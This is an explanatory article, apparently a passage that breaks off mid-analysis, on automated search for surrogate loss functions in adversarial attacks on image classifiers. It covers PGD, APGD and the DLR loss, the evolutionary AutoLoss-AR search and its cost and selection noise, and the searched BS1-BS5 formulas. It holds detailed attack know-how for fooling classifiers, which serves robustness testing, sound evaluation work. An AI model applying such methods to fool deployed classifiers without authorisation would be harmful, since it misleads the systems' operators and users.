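# Automated search for loss functions in adversarial attacks, and whether the losses found work on other models

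## Why an attack needs a substitute loss, and what searching for one means

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most work concerns image classifiers, which take a picture's pixel values and return a label such as "cat". The alteration to a picture can be too small to see. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, got Inception v3, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes, to mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. An adversarial attack is a procedure that looks for such alterations. Researchers use attacks mainly to test how robust a model is, and a weak attack is a poor test because it can miss errors.

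Most commonly used attacks work by increasing a loss function, a formula meant to grow as the model gets closer to a mistake. People wrote these formulas by hand until 2021, when researchers began using programs to search for them. Such a search takes time and tunes the formula to one model, so its practical value depends largely on whether the formula also produces strong attacks on other models.

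The threat model specifies what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change the input. Here the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. The size of the change, measured by some norm, may not exceed a number ε (epsilon). Under the L∞ norm, every pixel value may change at once, but none by more than ε. The L2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L0 norm limits the number of altered pixels.

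CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, is a typical example. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit is L∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets each value change by at most 8. Xia, Li and Li (2021), in *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search*, attacked a classifier that Wong, Rice and Kolter had trained in 2020 to resist attacks within this limit. The classifier labels 83.34% of the clean test images correctly, and 46.01% after a standard attack has altered them. The second figure is the adversarial accuracy. For a fixed model, a lower adversarial accuracy means a stronger attack, which is easy to misread because a low figure is a bad result in papers on defences.

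### The true risk and its two approximations

What one would like to know is the adversarial risk, the expected worst-case error:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)} \ell_{0-1}(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

Here f is the model, x is an image with true label y from the data distribution D, and B(x, ε) is the set of images that the threat model allows. The 0-1 loss is 1 if the model mislabels x′ and 0 otherwise. Its maximum over B(x, ε) is 1 if the model mislabels at least one image in the set, so R is the share of inputs for which such an image exists.

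Gradient-based attacks cannot maximise the 0-1 loss directly. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck (logits are the raw class scores, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities). The 0-1 loss is 0. If changing some pixels raises the dog logit to 4.9, the loss is still 0, although the picture is now very close to fooling the model. The loss jumps to 1 only when the dog logit overtakes the cat logit. Its slope is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at the jump, so it gives no direction in which to change the pixels. Attacks therefore usually maximise a surrogate loss instead, which is a function with useful gradients.

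This substitution costs accuracy at two stages, and Xia and colleagues give each stage its own quantity. The first, R′, assumes that the attacker can maximise the surrogate loss ℓₛ perfectly:

$$R' = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{0-1}(f(x'),y)\big],\qquad x'=\arg\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)}\ell_s(f(x'),y)$$

Nobody can do that on a deep network. R″ therefore replaces the perfect maximum with whatever image a real algorithm m arrives at:

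$$R'' = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{0-1}(f(x'),y)\big],\qquad x'=m(f,x,y,B,\epsilon,\ell_s)$$

In both, the surrogate only determines which image is used, and error is still measured with the 0-1 loss. Neither R′ nor R″ can exceed R, because an allowed image that fools the model proves that one exists. Either R′ or R″ can be the larger of the two. For example, if the surrogate is highest at a correctly labelled image, an algorithm that stalls before reaching it may happen to end on a mislabelled one.

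Xia and colleagues call the difference R − R″ the approximation error, and they look for the surrogate that makes it smallest. R is unknown, which might seem to rule this out. But R does not depend on the surrogate. With the model, the data and the allowed changes fixed, it is a constant, and so

$$\arg\min_{\ell_s}\,(R - R'') = \arg\max_{\ell_s}\, R''$$

A program can score a candidate loss by running an attack with it and counting the model's errors. Every error counted is real, so the count can't exceed the number of errors that a perfect attack would find. Papers report adversarial accuracy as 1 − R″, where R″ is the model's error rate under the attack. The count doesn't show how many errors the attack still misses, even with the best loss.

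That gap can be very large. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) had already distinguished the true risk from the risk that a particular attack measures, and called the difference "obscurity". PixelDefend, one of the defences they tested, had a reported accuracy of 75% under attack on CIFAR-10, and their stronger attack reduced it to below 10%. Much of their improvement came from the algorithm, in particular from methods that probe the model in random directions and need no exact gradients, but the choice of loss also affects how strong an attack is.

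### Projected gradient descent

The standard choice for the algorithm m is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established it as the usual test. Under an L∞ limit it runs as follows:

1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Pass the current image through the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
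3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set: a value that has strayed further than ε from the original returns to the limit, and a value outside the valid pixel range returns to that range.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget of steps runs out.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

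$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell_s(f(x^t),y))\big)$$

A number after the name gives the count of steps, so PGD-100 takes a hundred. (The attack goes uphill; "descent" makes sense if one thinks of it as minimising the negative loss.)

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima. However, these were cross-entropy losses, and their similarity is weak evidence about how many errors PGD would have found with a different surrogate loss.

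*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies a separate weakness in the fixed step size, which the user has to guess and which doesn't adapt to the attack's progress. The paper introduces Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with a step size of 2ε and adds momentum by carrying a quarter of each move over into the next. APGD can halve the step size at set checkpoints, which get closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 steps, they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it resumes from the best point it has found. The user chooses only the number of steps.

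### Three losses made by hand

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the true class, and $z_{\pi_1}, z_{\pi_2}, z_{\pi_3}$ are the three highest logits in descending order. The table lists the three handcrafted losses used as baselines for the searched ones, with their values for the cat picture above and for the same picture on a model whose logits are all ten times as large. The two models make identical decisions on every input.

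| Loss | Formula | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 50, 30, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$ | 0.14 | 0.000000002 |
| Margin (CW) | $\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$ | −2 | −20 |
| DLR | $-\dfrac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$ | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. Attacks took it from training, where the network minimises it; the attacker maximises it instead. It gives a weak gradient when the model is confident in the true class. The gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, with weight $p_y - 1$ on the true class $y$ and weight $p_i$ on each other class $i$, where $p$ stands for the probabilities. When $p_y$ is close to 1, all the weights are close to zero. In the last column of the table, the runner-up has a probability of about two in a billion, and ordinary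 32-bit arithmetic rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1. The true class then has zero weight, so the gradient loses part of its direction as well as its size.

Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. The gradient was zero for nearly every pixel value and PGD achieved little, but dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no decision, gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, also trace the failures of cross-entropy attacks to rounding and underflow. They divide the logits by the gap between the top two and multiply them by a factor derived from theory before taking the cross-entropy. They report stronger attacks with this loss than with any of the three in the table, so analysis by hand still produces rivals to searched losses.

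The margin loss goes back to Carlini and Wagner, who compared seven hand-made objectives and found that the best was three times better than the worst, cross-entropy. Their attack looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, which is a somewhat different task from maximising a loss within a fixed limit. They preferred logits because the logit of the target class changes almost linearly on the way from a clean image to an adversarial one, whereas the probability stays flat and then rises steeply. The margin is also easy to interpret because it is positive exactly when the model is wrong.

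This property matters for the gap between R and R′. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) proves that perfectly maximising the margin finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. Cross-entropy has no such guarantee, and the paper constructs a case where it fails. With ten classes, one allowed image gives the true class a probability of 0.11, a second class 0.09 and every other class 0.10. Another gives the true class 0.49, the second class 0.51 and the rest 0. Only the second image fools the model, but its cross-entropy is about 0.71, against 2.21 for the first, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy perfectly picks the first. For the margin loss, R′ equals R, so any adversarial examples the attack still misses are due to the algorithm, and a searched loss can beat the margin only by being easier to maximise.

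Still, the margin scales with the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could in principle hide its gradients as well. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. As the table shows, the DLR doesn't change when a constant is added to all logits or when they are all multiplied by a positive constant. For a correctly classified image it lies between −1 and 0, and the denominator makes it higher when the second-highest logit is close to that of the true class and the third is well below both.

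Croce and Hein compared all three losses on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. Under APGD, the models' average accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with DLR. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR thus lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while switching from momentum PGD with a good fixed step to APGD lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9 points, depending on the loss. The averages for the margin and DLR are close, but on single models the margin did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. On models trained for L2 robustness, the three losses hardly differed.

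A more recent case is unusual because the true risk is known in advance. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) set its largest perturbation limit at ε = 255/255. This lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so adversarial accuracy must be zero for any model that ever gives more than one label. Yet APGD with cross-entropy failed to reach zero on one of the models, even after extensive tuning. The researchers then switched to a loss they call a modified DLR, but their printed formula has no denominator and is the plain margin loss.

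Different attacks fail on different models, so Croce and Hein combined four into AutoAttack: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with a DLR variant aimed at chosen wrong classes, a boundary-seeking attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which only queries the model and uses no gradients. AutoAttack needs no tuning by the user, and it became the standard evaluation on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust models (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020).

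### Transfer of losses and transfer of examples

"Transfer" in this field usually means example transfer, rather than the reuse of a loss on another model. In example transfer, an attacker makes a perturbed image on one model and tries the same image on another, to which the attacker may have no access. Success depends heavily on how similar the two models are. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested images made on the network ResNet-50 with a basic iterative attack at ε = 16/255. The images fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, a transformer, 7.5% of the time. The literature calls the model used to make the images the surrogate model, where "surrogate" has a different meaning than in "surrogate loss".

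Loss transfer reuses a formula but no images. The attacker takes a loss that a program found on one model (the search model) and uses it to run a fresh attack on a second, unseen model, with the second model's own gradients. Xia and colleagues distilled five readable formulas from their searches, BS1 to BS5, and tested them on classifiers not used in those searches. One was the Wong, Rice and Kolter model from the example above. PGD-100 with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy to 46.01%, and changing only the loss to BS5 lowered it to 43.67%, which means 234 more errors on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, later used four of the same formulas in their own attack, which is also loss transfer. Poor results in example transfer don't count against loss transfer, the subject here, because the attacker has full access to the new model and starts over.

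There is some reason to expect a loss found on one model to work on others. It takes only logits and a label as input, so the same formula runs on any classifier that outputs logits, whatever its architecture. But R″ depends on the model, the data, the allowed changes and the algorithm as well as on the loss. A search varies only the loss and holds the rest fixed, so the best loss under one set of conditions is not guaranteed to be the best under another.

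### What a search consists of

A search for a loss needs a space of candidates, a way to score them and a procedure for deciding which to try. The space may be every formula that a program can build from operations such as addition, logarithm and maximum, or a short list of losses already in use. The natural score is R″ on a sample of images. The search can try every loss on a short list, but an open-ended space of formulas calls for something like simulated evolution.

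The idea came from the search for training losses. *AutoLoss-Zero* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2021) evolved formulas from elementary operations for tasks such as object detection, and reported that the resulting losses also worked on other networks and datasets. As with attacks, the measures of success in those tasks tend to give no usable gradient. Scoring a candidate attack loss takes less computation than scoring a training loss, because it requires only a short attack on a trained model rather than training a network. Xia and colleagues adapted the AutoLoss-Zero scheme to attacks under the name AutoLoss-AR.

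## Evolving loss formulas from scratch against one model

AutoLoss-AR attacks one trained model thousands of times, each time with a different loss formula, and builds new formulas from the ones that caused the most errors. Xia and colleagues' method is a form of genetic programming, which imitates natural selection and inheritance.

### Loss functions as trees

A program that recombines formulas has to be able to take them apart, so AutoLoss-AR stores each one as an expression tree. The leaves are inputs, and every other node is an operation on the nodes directly below it. There are four inputs: the logits z, the one-hot label q (a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for all others), and the constants 0 and 1. There are twelve operations:

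| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Add | $x + y$ |
| Mul | $x \times y$ |
| Neg | $-x$ |
| Abs | $\lvert x\rvert$ |
| Inv | $\mathrm{sign}(x)/(\lvert x\rvert+\gamma)$ |
| Sqrt | $\mathrm{sign}(x)\cdot\sqrt{\lvert x\rvert+\gamma}$ |
| Square | $x^2$ |
| Exp | $e^x$ |
| Log | $\mathrm{sign}(x)\cdot\log(\lvert x\rvert+\gamma)$ |
| Max | largest entry over the classes |
| Sum | sum over the classes |
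| Softmax | probabilities over the classes |

The small constant γ prevents division by zero, and the sign factors let roots and logarithms accept negative numbers. The operations above Max in the table act on each class separately. A tree may produce one number per class or a single number, so a fixed last step sums the output and averages it over the images in the batch.

Cross-entropy is a small tree in this notation:

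```
Neg
└─ Mul
   ├─ q
   └─ Log
      └─ Softmax
         └─ z
```

The cat picture from the previous section has logits 5, 3 and 1. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and Log turns those into −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. Multiplying by q = (1, 0, 0) sets the last two to zero, and Neg makes the first positive. The fixed sum then gives 0.14, the same value as the usual formula.

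The margin loss takes more work, because no operation picks the largest logit among the wrong classes. One way to get it is to push the true logit out of the running before taking the maximum:

$$\mathrm{Add}\big(\mathrm{Max}(\mathrm{Add}(z,\mathrm{Neg}(\mathrm{Mul}(q,\mathrm{Exp}(\mathrm{Exp}(1)))))),\ \mathrm{Neg}(\mathrm{Sum}(\mathrm{Mul}(z,q)))\big)$$

Exp(Exp(1)) is about 15.15. Subtracting it from the true logit alone changes 5, 3, 1 into −10.15, 3, 1, so the maximum is now 3, the dog logit. The second half picks out the true logit, 5, and the result is 3 − 5 = −2. If the true class leads by more than 15, this constant is too small, but a third Exp raises it to 3.8 million. This tree goes seven levels below its top node, compared with four for the cross-entropy tree. Xia and colleagues allow a depth of 25, which leaves room for many formulas that nobody would write by hand.

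The number of possible trees grows quickly with depth. With four inputs, ten unary operations and two binary operations, there are 76 trees at most one level deep, about 12,000 at most two levels deep and about 300 million at most three. Up to four levels, the depth of cross-entropy, there are about 2 × 10¹⁷. Many of them are the same function written differently, but no program could try them all.

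The search is "from scratch" in that it starts from random trees rather than known losses. It still draws on human knowledge, because Xia and colleagues looked at handcrafted losses, including cross-entropy and the margin, when choosing the inputs and operations. They used logits as the input to widen the search space, and included Softmax so that the search could still easily find losses based on probabilities.

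### The evolutionary loop

A search runs as follows:

1. Generate 100 random trees.
2. Run PGD-10 with each tree as the loss on 1,000 images, and record the share of images that the model mislabels afterwards. This share is the tree's fitness. A tree whose value is infinite or undefined gets a fitness of 0.
3. Draw three trees at random and keep the fittest. Repeat this "tournament" to choose the parents of the next generation.
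4. Pair up the parents. With probability 0.5, pick a random node in each of the two and swap the branches that start there (crossover).
5. With probability 0.3, change a tree at random, for example by replacing one branch with a newly generated one (mutation).
6. Return to step 2 with the new trees, and stop after 50 generations.

The fitness in step 2 is the quantity R″ from the previous section, estimated on a sample.

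Crossover can produce both useful and useless offspring from the same parents. Suppose one parent is the cross-entropy tree and the other is Neg(Mul(z, q)), which is minus the true logit. If crossover swaps the branch Softmax(z) with the branch Mul(z, q), the first child is Neg(Mul(q, Log(Mul(z, q)))). For a positive true logit, this equals minus its logarithm, which rises as the true logit falls towards zero, so the attack can use it. The second child is Neg(Softmax(z)). Probabilities add up to 1, so after the fixed sum this loss is −1 for every image. The formula is valid but gives the attack no gradient to follow, so it will lose most of its tournaments.

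Tournaments of three favour good trees only mildly. If 100 tournaments fill the next generation, the best tree wins about three of them on average, and a middling tree wins slightly less than one. This keeps some variety in the population, which is useful when a mediocre tree contains a branch that would work well in another tree.

Invalid trees are easy to produce. For example, Exp(Exp(z)) with a logit of 5 is about 10⁶⁴, which is too large for 32-bit arithmetic. Giving such trees a fitness of 0 excludes them from selection and, as Xia and colleagues note, saves some time.

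AutoLoss-Zero does more to avoid wasted evaluations, because each one means training a network. On four GPUs, Li and colleagues could run only about 300 evaluations in 48 hours. Their program therefore tests each candidate on five stored network outputs before any training. It adjusts the outputs directly to minimise the candidate loss, and rejects the candidate if the task's performance measure doesn't improve enough. This needs no pass through the network, so one GPU can screen 500 to 1,000 losses a minute. The program also compares the size of the gradients on the same five samples, and reuses the old score if two losses agree to two significant digits. With both filters and an early stop for invalid values, it could process more than a million candidates in the same 48 hours.

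Xia and colleagues describe giving invalid trees a score of zero, but they describe no check for duplicates, which are probably common in their search. Some duplicates are hard to spot because PGD under an L∞ limit uses only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic a loss and any increasing function of it produce the same attack. For example, the margin and the exponential of the margin are different trees with different gradient sizes, but they would move every pixel in the same direction. A search therefore covers fewer distinct attacks than trees.

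### What a search costs

Fifty generations of 100 trees make at most 5,000 candidates. Each one attacks 1,000 images for 10 steps, and each step needs one gradient per image, which means a forward and a backward pass through the network. The total is

$$5{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 10 = 50\ \text{million image gradients.}$$

The real figure is probably lower. If crossover and mutation are independent, a parent passes through both unchanged with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, in which case the program can reuse its score. That leaves about 3,300 new candidates to evaluate, or 33 million gradients.

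One run of PGD-100 on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 takes 1 million gradients, so a single search takes as much computation as 33 to 50 full evaluations with a known loss. This is also close to the computation needed to train a robust model. Adversarial training with ten attack steps per image needs about 550,000 gradients for each pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so 50 million gradients would be enough for about 90 passes. Xia and colleagues ran their searches on four V100 GPUs and call the process time-consuming, but don't give a duration.

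Someone testing one new model would hardly run such a large search for a slightly lower figure. Reusing formulas from an earlier search takes less computation. With PGD-100, trying all five of the simplified formulas that Xia and colleagues published takes 5 million gradients, a tenth of the upper estimate for a search. Trying only one takes 1 million, the same as any handcrafted loss.

### Results on the search models

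Xia and colleagues ran searches on ten adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10, under the L∞ and L2 norms, and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. On all ten, the best searched loss lowered adversarial accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points more than the best handcrafted one. The table shows a large, a medium and a small gain, on models from Sehwag and colleagues (2021), Cui and colleagues (2021) and Wu and colleagues (2020).

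| Search model | Best handcrafted loss | Searched loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag 2021 | 56.37% | 54.76% | −1.61 |
| Cui 2021 | 53.75% | 52.79% | −0.96 |
| Wu 2020, L2 | 73.91% | 73.69% | −0.22 |

On 10,000 test images, these differences come to 161, 96 and 22 additional errors. The small gain on the L2 model fits Croce and Hein's observation that the handcrafted losses hardly differ on models trained for L2 robustness, which would leave a search little room for improvement.

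All the gains are small compared with the average of 5.5 points that Croce and Hein gained by replacing cross-entropy with DLR. In another version of their paper, Xia and colleagues also test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and report gains of 0.9 to 2.9 points over the handcrafted baseline on MNIST and 0.7 to 2.0 on CIFAR-10.

Because a search begins with random trees, two searches on the same model can end with different losses. Xia and colleagues ran the search 15 times on each of six models. The resulting loss beat the best handcrafted one in 9, 12, 12, 12, 8 and 12 of the 15 runs, or 65 of 90 (72%) overall. The other 25 searches used their whole budget without improving on an existing formula. On the model with 8 successes, two searches would both fail about one time in five.

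A failed search is easy to recognise by running the margin loss as well and comparing the two error counts. One can then keep the better attack, so a failure wastes only computation. If 72% of searches succeed, finding a good loss takes about 1.4 searches on average, or up to 70 million gradients.

### The missing random-search control

The results show that the space of trees contains losses that beat the handcrafted ones. It is less clear whether evolution is needed to find them, because Xia and colleagues do not report a comparison with random search. A simple control would be to generate 5,000 random trees, score them on the same 1,000 images and keep the best.

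Li and colleagues did compare their search for training losses, AutoLoss-Zero, with random search, which did far worse. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, and the score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. With 300 evaluations, the best loss from random search scored 2.2, against 80.7 for AutoLoss-Zero. In object detection the scores were 0.0 and 38.1. However, AutoLoss-Zero uses filters as well as evolution. When Li and colleagues added the components one at a time, evolution without filters could still find proper losses for segmentation, though inefficiently. In object detection, which requires four formulas at once, the search found nothing that scored above zero in a reasonable time until they added the filter for unpromising losses. A good part of the advantage over random search therefore comes from that filter, which AutoLoss-AR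 doesn't have.

Random search would probably do much better on attack losses than on training losses. Most random training losses leave a network no better than guessing, so nearly all candidates score about equally badly. In an attack, the four-node tree Neg(Mul(z, q)) is enough to lower the true logit and cause errors. Even a loss with no gradient scores above zero, because the model mislabels some clean images. So there are many half-decent formulas, and their scores differ. This helps both evolution and random search, and it is hard to guess how large the difference between them would be with 5,000 candidates each.

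Evidence from more recent search programs is mixed on whether elaborate search beats simpler methods. Instead of using random crossover and mutation, several of these programs have a large language model rewrite and combine candidate programs. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares such systems with much simpler procedures under the same budget, and in every setting at least one simple procedure matched or beat the purpose-built system. However, *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes tests in which choosing parents by their scores consistently beat both random search and hill climbing, with random search improving the slowest. The budget may also matter. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites work by Oved and colleagues in which the ranking of search strategies could reverse when the budget changed, so a control at 300 evaluations provides little evidence about the result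 at 5,000.

Studies often omit this control. *Lineage Is Memory* also cites an audit by Yang and Shi (2026) of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking. None had run a random search with an equal budget or reported how much results varied between runs on a sealed test set. Xia and colleagues at least give success counts for repeated runs.

The gap matters little to anyone who only wants to reuse the formulas, because a loss that finds more errors does so however the program found it. It does matter to someone planning a new search, who might get the same result from a few lines of code that sample trees at random.

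### Choosing winners on 1,000 images

A search picks the loss with the highest score on its sample, and that score is partly luck. If a model gets 55% of images right under attack, 95% of random samples of 1,000 images will give a figure within about 3 points of that. Most of this error cancels when a search compares two losses on the same images, because an image that is unusually easy to attack raises both scores. The remaining error comes from images on which one loss succeeds and the other fails.

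For example, suppose two losses are equally strong overall but disagree on 4% of images, or 40 of the 1,000 in the sample. Each loss is equally likely to win each of these 40, so the typical gap between their scores (one standard deviation) is about 6 images, or 0.6 points. If a hundred candidates were all exactly as strong as the margin loss, and chance affected each one independently, the best would appear to beat the margin loss by about 2.5 standard deviations, or 1.6 points. That is as large as the biggest gain in the results, and it would be due entirely to chance. The effect is reduced in an evolving population because related trees tend to succeed and fail on the same images, but fifty rounds of selection on the same 1,000 images increase it.

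Luck in the search can't explain the larger reported gains. Xia and colleagues measured the gains on the entire test set, but they don't say whether the 1,000 search images belong to it. If the images come from elsewhere, luck in the search doesn't affect the final test. If they are test images, they make up a tenth of the final test, so a lucky lead of 1.6 points on them adds only 0.16 points to the total. This would account for most of the 0.22-point gain on the L2 model but only a tenth of the 1.61-point gain on Sehwag's. On the L2 model the losses probably disagree on fewer images, so luck would add even less. Li and colleagues avoided the question by setting aside part of the training set for scoring: 1,500 images for segmentation and 5,000 for object detection.

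Even with a clean final test, the program may discard a better loss for one that scored higher by luck. Nobody seems to have measured this for attack losses, but Patel and Patel (2026), in *EvoRank*, measured it in a search for a ranking loss. The task was to order the hotels that Expedia shows for a query so that those users book or click are near the top. The standard method, LambdaMART, adds up many small decision trees, and a gradient function determines how each new tree corrects the order so far. A language model repeatedly rewrote this function. For each version, the program trained a ranker on part of a sample of 8,000 queries and scored it on the rest, initially 1,600 queries. The score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and measures the quality of the top ten places.

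The rewritten functions improved steadily on these scoring queries. Patel and Patel then tested the winners on about 60,000 queries not used in the search. The best one beat the starting function by 0.0002, which is indistinguishable from zero. Random search with an equal budget did as well or better, and all of these losses did significantly worse than an ordinary LambdaMART with tuned settings. This was because single components of the formulas mostly changed the score by less than 0.005, which is smaller than the scoring sample's margin of error of 0.007 to 0.009.

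Of the remedies tried, only a larger scoring sample improved the results on new queries. Increasing the sample from 1,600 to 6,000 queries halved the noise, about as much as statistics predicts, and tripled the gain that carried over to the held-out queries. Giving the language model expert knowledge made the search faster but did not improve those results, and detailed feedback on each candidate made no measurable difference.

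In a second experiment, the same program searched over whole ranking pipelines, including the input features and the combination of models. The possible improvements were larger there, and about 70% of the gain on the scoring sample carried over to new queries. Patel and Patel conclude that the size of the available improvements relative to the noise decides the outcome. They recommend building one good candidate by hand before any search, and going ahead only if its gain is at least 2.5 times the noise.

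Attack losses fall between these two experiments. In the example above, 1,000 images leave a margin of error of a little over 1 point. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss improved attacks by about 4.5 points on average in Croce and Hein's comparison, so a sample of this size is usually enough to distinguish a good loss from a mediocre one. Switching again to a searched loss added 0.2 to 1.6 points, about the size of the noise. AutoLoss-AR should therefore match the best handcrafted losses fairly reliably, but its choice among its own finalists should depend partly on luck. The repeat runs are consistent with this, although a search can also fail because it never generated a better tree.

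The comparison is limited because Patel and Patel used one dataset and only three runs per condition, and because each of their candidates had to train a new ranker, whereas an attack loss is applied to a fixed model. Still, selecting the maximum of many noisy scores causes the same problem in both settings, and reducing it for attacks would take little compute. One could score all candidates on 1,000 images as before, then run the best 50 on 10,000 new ones. With PGD-10, this takes another 5 million gradients, a tenth of the upper estimate for the search. Patel and Patel propose a similar two-stage scheme as the next step for their system.

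All 5,000 candidates are tested on the same network, so the search can produce a loss that is too closely fitted to it. Using more images would not prevent this, because a formula can exploit peculiarities of the network that are present on every image, such as the typical size of its logits. For instance, a tree that contains the constant 1 next to a logit behaves differently when the logits are around 5 than when they are around 50. To find out how much a searched loss depends on such peculiarities, one has to run it on other models.

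## What the found formulas do: gradient analysis and loss-surface plots

These are the five formulas that Xia and colleagues distilled from their searches, with $z$ for the logits and $q$ for the one-hot label:

| Loss | Formula | Uses the true label |
|---|---|---|
| BS1 | $\exp\big(10\,\mathrm{softmax}(z)/\max(\mathrm{softmax}(z))\big)$ | No |
| BS2 | $\exp\big(-\max(\mathrm{softmax}(z+2\,\mathrm{softmax}(5z)))\big)$ | No |
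| BS3 | $\mathrm{softmax}\big(-\mathrm{softmax}(e^{z}\cdot 2z)\big)\cdot\big(\mathrm{softmax}(2z)+2q\big)$ | Yes |
| BS4 | $\big(\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{softmax}(2z)+z-q)-q\big)^2$ | Yes |
| BS5 | $\exp\big(-\max(\mathrm{softmax}(\exp(\mathrm{softmax}(e^{z}+z)+1)+z)+1)\big)$ | No |

BS1, BS3 and BS4 give one number per class, and the fixed last step of the search adds these up. BS2 and BS5 give a single number.

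### Losses without the true label

BS1, BS2 and BS5 contain no $q$, so their values don't depend on which class is the true one. They can only shrink the top class's lead. This works as long as the model classifies the input correctly, because the top class is then the true class.

Once the attack succeeds, the same formula can undo its success. Suppose the cat picture now has logits of 1.7 for cat and 1.8 for dog. The next step lowers the dog logit relative to the others because dog is the top class, and cat, as the runner-up, gains most. The model may well classify the picture as a cat again. With a fixed step size, the attack can cross the boundary repeatedly, and whether the last image fools the model depends partly on chance. An attack with one of these losses must therefore store any successful image it passes through, or stop at the first one. It must also check the starting image,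 because the Wong, Rice and Kolter model mislabels 1,666 of the 10,000 clean test images, and a label-free loss could push some of those back to the correct label.

Xia and colleagues do not say whether their PGD keeps successful images, but it probably does. On the same model, the label-free losses BS2 and BS5 reduce accuracy to 43.65% and 43.67% under PGD-100, slightly below BS3 and BS4, which use the label (43.73% and 43.76%). If only the last image had counted, the label-free losses should have done much worse. Anyone reusing them would need to check that their own code keeps successful images. APGD's rule of keeping the point with the highest loss isn't enough, because a label-free loss is highest where the model's prediction is least certain, and that point can lie on either side of the decision boundary.

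The same split shows up in an analysis by Guo and colleagues. Their MOS-Attack perturbs several copies of an image to raise eight losses together, including BS1 to BS4, and they recorded which losses came near the maximum on each copy. On about 60% of the copies, all eight did. On the rest, the two most common groups were BS1 with BS2, and the other six losses, which are the only ones that use the label. This is probably because those six keep rising as an image moves deeper into a wrong class, whereas BS1 and BS2 start to fall.

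### Changes to a formula that leave the attack unchanged

The chain rule explains why applying an increasing function to a loss leaves the attack the same. For any function φ with a positive slope,

$$\nabla_x\,\varphi(\ell_s) = \varphi'(\ell_s)\,\nabla_x \ell_s .$$

The factor $\varphi'(\ell_s)$ is positive and the same for every pixel value of the image, so it can't change the gradient signs that PGD follows under an L∞ limit. It also has no effect on an L2 attack that scales each gradient to a fixed length. The result also holds for APGD, whose step-size rule depends only on whether the loss went up and whether it beat the previous best, since applying an increasing function to the loss changes neither.

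This makes the outer exp in BS2 and BS5 redundant, along with the last "+1" in BS5. This kind of search doesn't select against such parts, because a tree scores the same with or without a useless node on top.

The equivalence can fail when numbers are rounded. The losses $-\log p_y$ and $-p_y$ are increasing functions of each other, but if $p_y$ is so small that the computer stores it as zero, $-p_y$ has no gradient. The equivalence also fails when an attack combines several losses, as MOS-Attack does. BS1 is never below $e^{10}$, about 22,000, while BS2 never exceeds 1. Taking the logarithm of BS1 would not change an attack that used BS1 alone, but it would change the balance between BS1 and BS2 in an attack that used both.

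The exp in BS1 is a different matter, because it acts on each class before the sum. Dividing each probability by the largest one cancels the denominator of the softmax and leaves $r_i = e^{z_i - z_{\text{top}}}$, so

$$\mathrm{BS1} = \sum_i e^{10\,r_i}.$$

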